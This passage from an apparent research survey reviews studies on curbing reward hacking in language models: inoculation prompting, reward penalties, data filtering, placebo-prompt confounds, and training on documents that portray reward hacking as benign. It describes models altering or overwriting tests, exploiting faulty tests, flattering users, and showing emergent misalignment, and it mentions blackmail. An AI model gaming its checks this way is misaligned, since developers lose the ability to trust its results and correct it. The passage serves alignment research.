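| Ask for the exploit in training only (inoculation) | Nearly absent once the request is gone | Fall early, then partly recover |
| Lower the reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recover and keep improving |
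| Remove the cheating examples before training | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the best result |

Depending on its size, the penalty reduced the reward for cheating to between 0.25 and 0.75, so cheating still earned more than failing but less than a correct solution. In this task, a program could apply the penalty by checking whether the model had altered the files. Where such a check is available, or somebody can clean the data once, correcting the feedback works better than inoculation, which changes what the feedback means. Inoculation is more useful when nobody can reliably identify the bad examples.

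*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also compared inoculation with penalties. One of its two tasks let the model overwrite tests, and the other partly rewarded flattery in medical conversations. The best remedies performed about as well as training without the loophole, but inoculation itself gave only partial protection, according to Africa and Holmes's summary.

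*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a method that trains the model under a task prompt that doesn't ask for the exploit. A second term in the objective keeps the model's answers under the default prompt close to the original model's. Ordinary reward training led to cheating in 49.8% of coding answers under the training prompt. Adding the term suppressed cheating under every prompt tested and kept the gain in accuracy. Holding the whole model close to the original also reduced cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from learning.

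### How much of the effect comes from the prompt's meaning?

A model may learn to show a behaviour only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt says, so removing any fixed prompt could make the behaviour rarer. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven set-ups by replacing inoculation prompts with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey. In several set-ups, the irrelevant sentence also suppressed unwanted behaviour, and in a few experiments it did so as effectively as the inoculation prompt.

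A fixed prompt can suppress wanted behaviour for the same reason. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in French but not playfully, a single prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both. Using thousands of rewordings of that prompt instead brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. But in most other set-ups, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted behaviour.

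These results still leave a role for the prompt's meaning. Irrelevant sentences did not suppress either habit in the Spanish and capitals task, and Riché and Warncke themselves conclude that when inoculation works well, it works mainly through its meaning. Wichers and colleagues had already found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports a benefit beyond that of placebo prompts. In its three models, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. But comparing inoculation only with no prompt will overstate how much the model learned from the prompt's meaning.

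### Explaining a norm and acting on it

A model can also learn to explain a norm without acting on it. The Google DeepMind team found that after midtraining, its early models could name the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether such knowledge affects later reward training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix loopholes. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits. The researchers then rewarded it on programming problems with faulty tests until it exploited the tests almost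 every time.

The model given the documents became more misaligned than models that had learned the same exploits without them. If the documents had changed what the exploits meant to the model, its other behaviour should have stayed much the same. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the researchers put the same message in the training prompt, the models exploited the tests just as often, but their misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to exploit them.

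Documents could still influence what the model learned from rewards. In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. After the same kind of reward training, the model gave consequentialist reasons more often. Neither the documents nor the rewards had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association, as in the cheese experiment, but can't easily override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character.

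Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one training environment, and larger or more specific sets of documents might work better. The results from Claude also complicate the distinction, since documents and stories reduced blackmail even though the model had probably already learned from many stories about AI systems that turn on people. But Claude's later reward training supported the documents' message, while the reward training in Jose and Stastny's experiment rewarded behaviour that the model associated with being misaligned.
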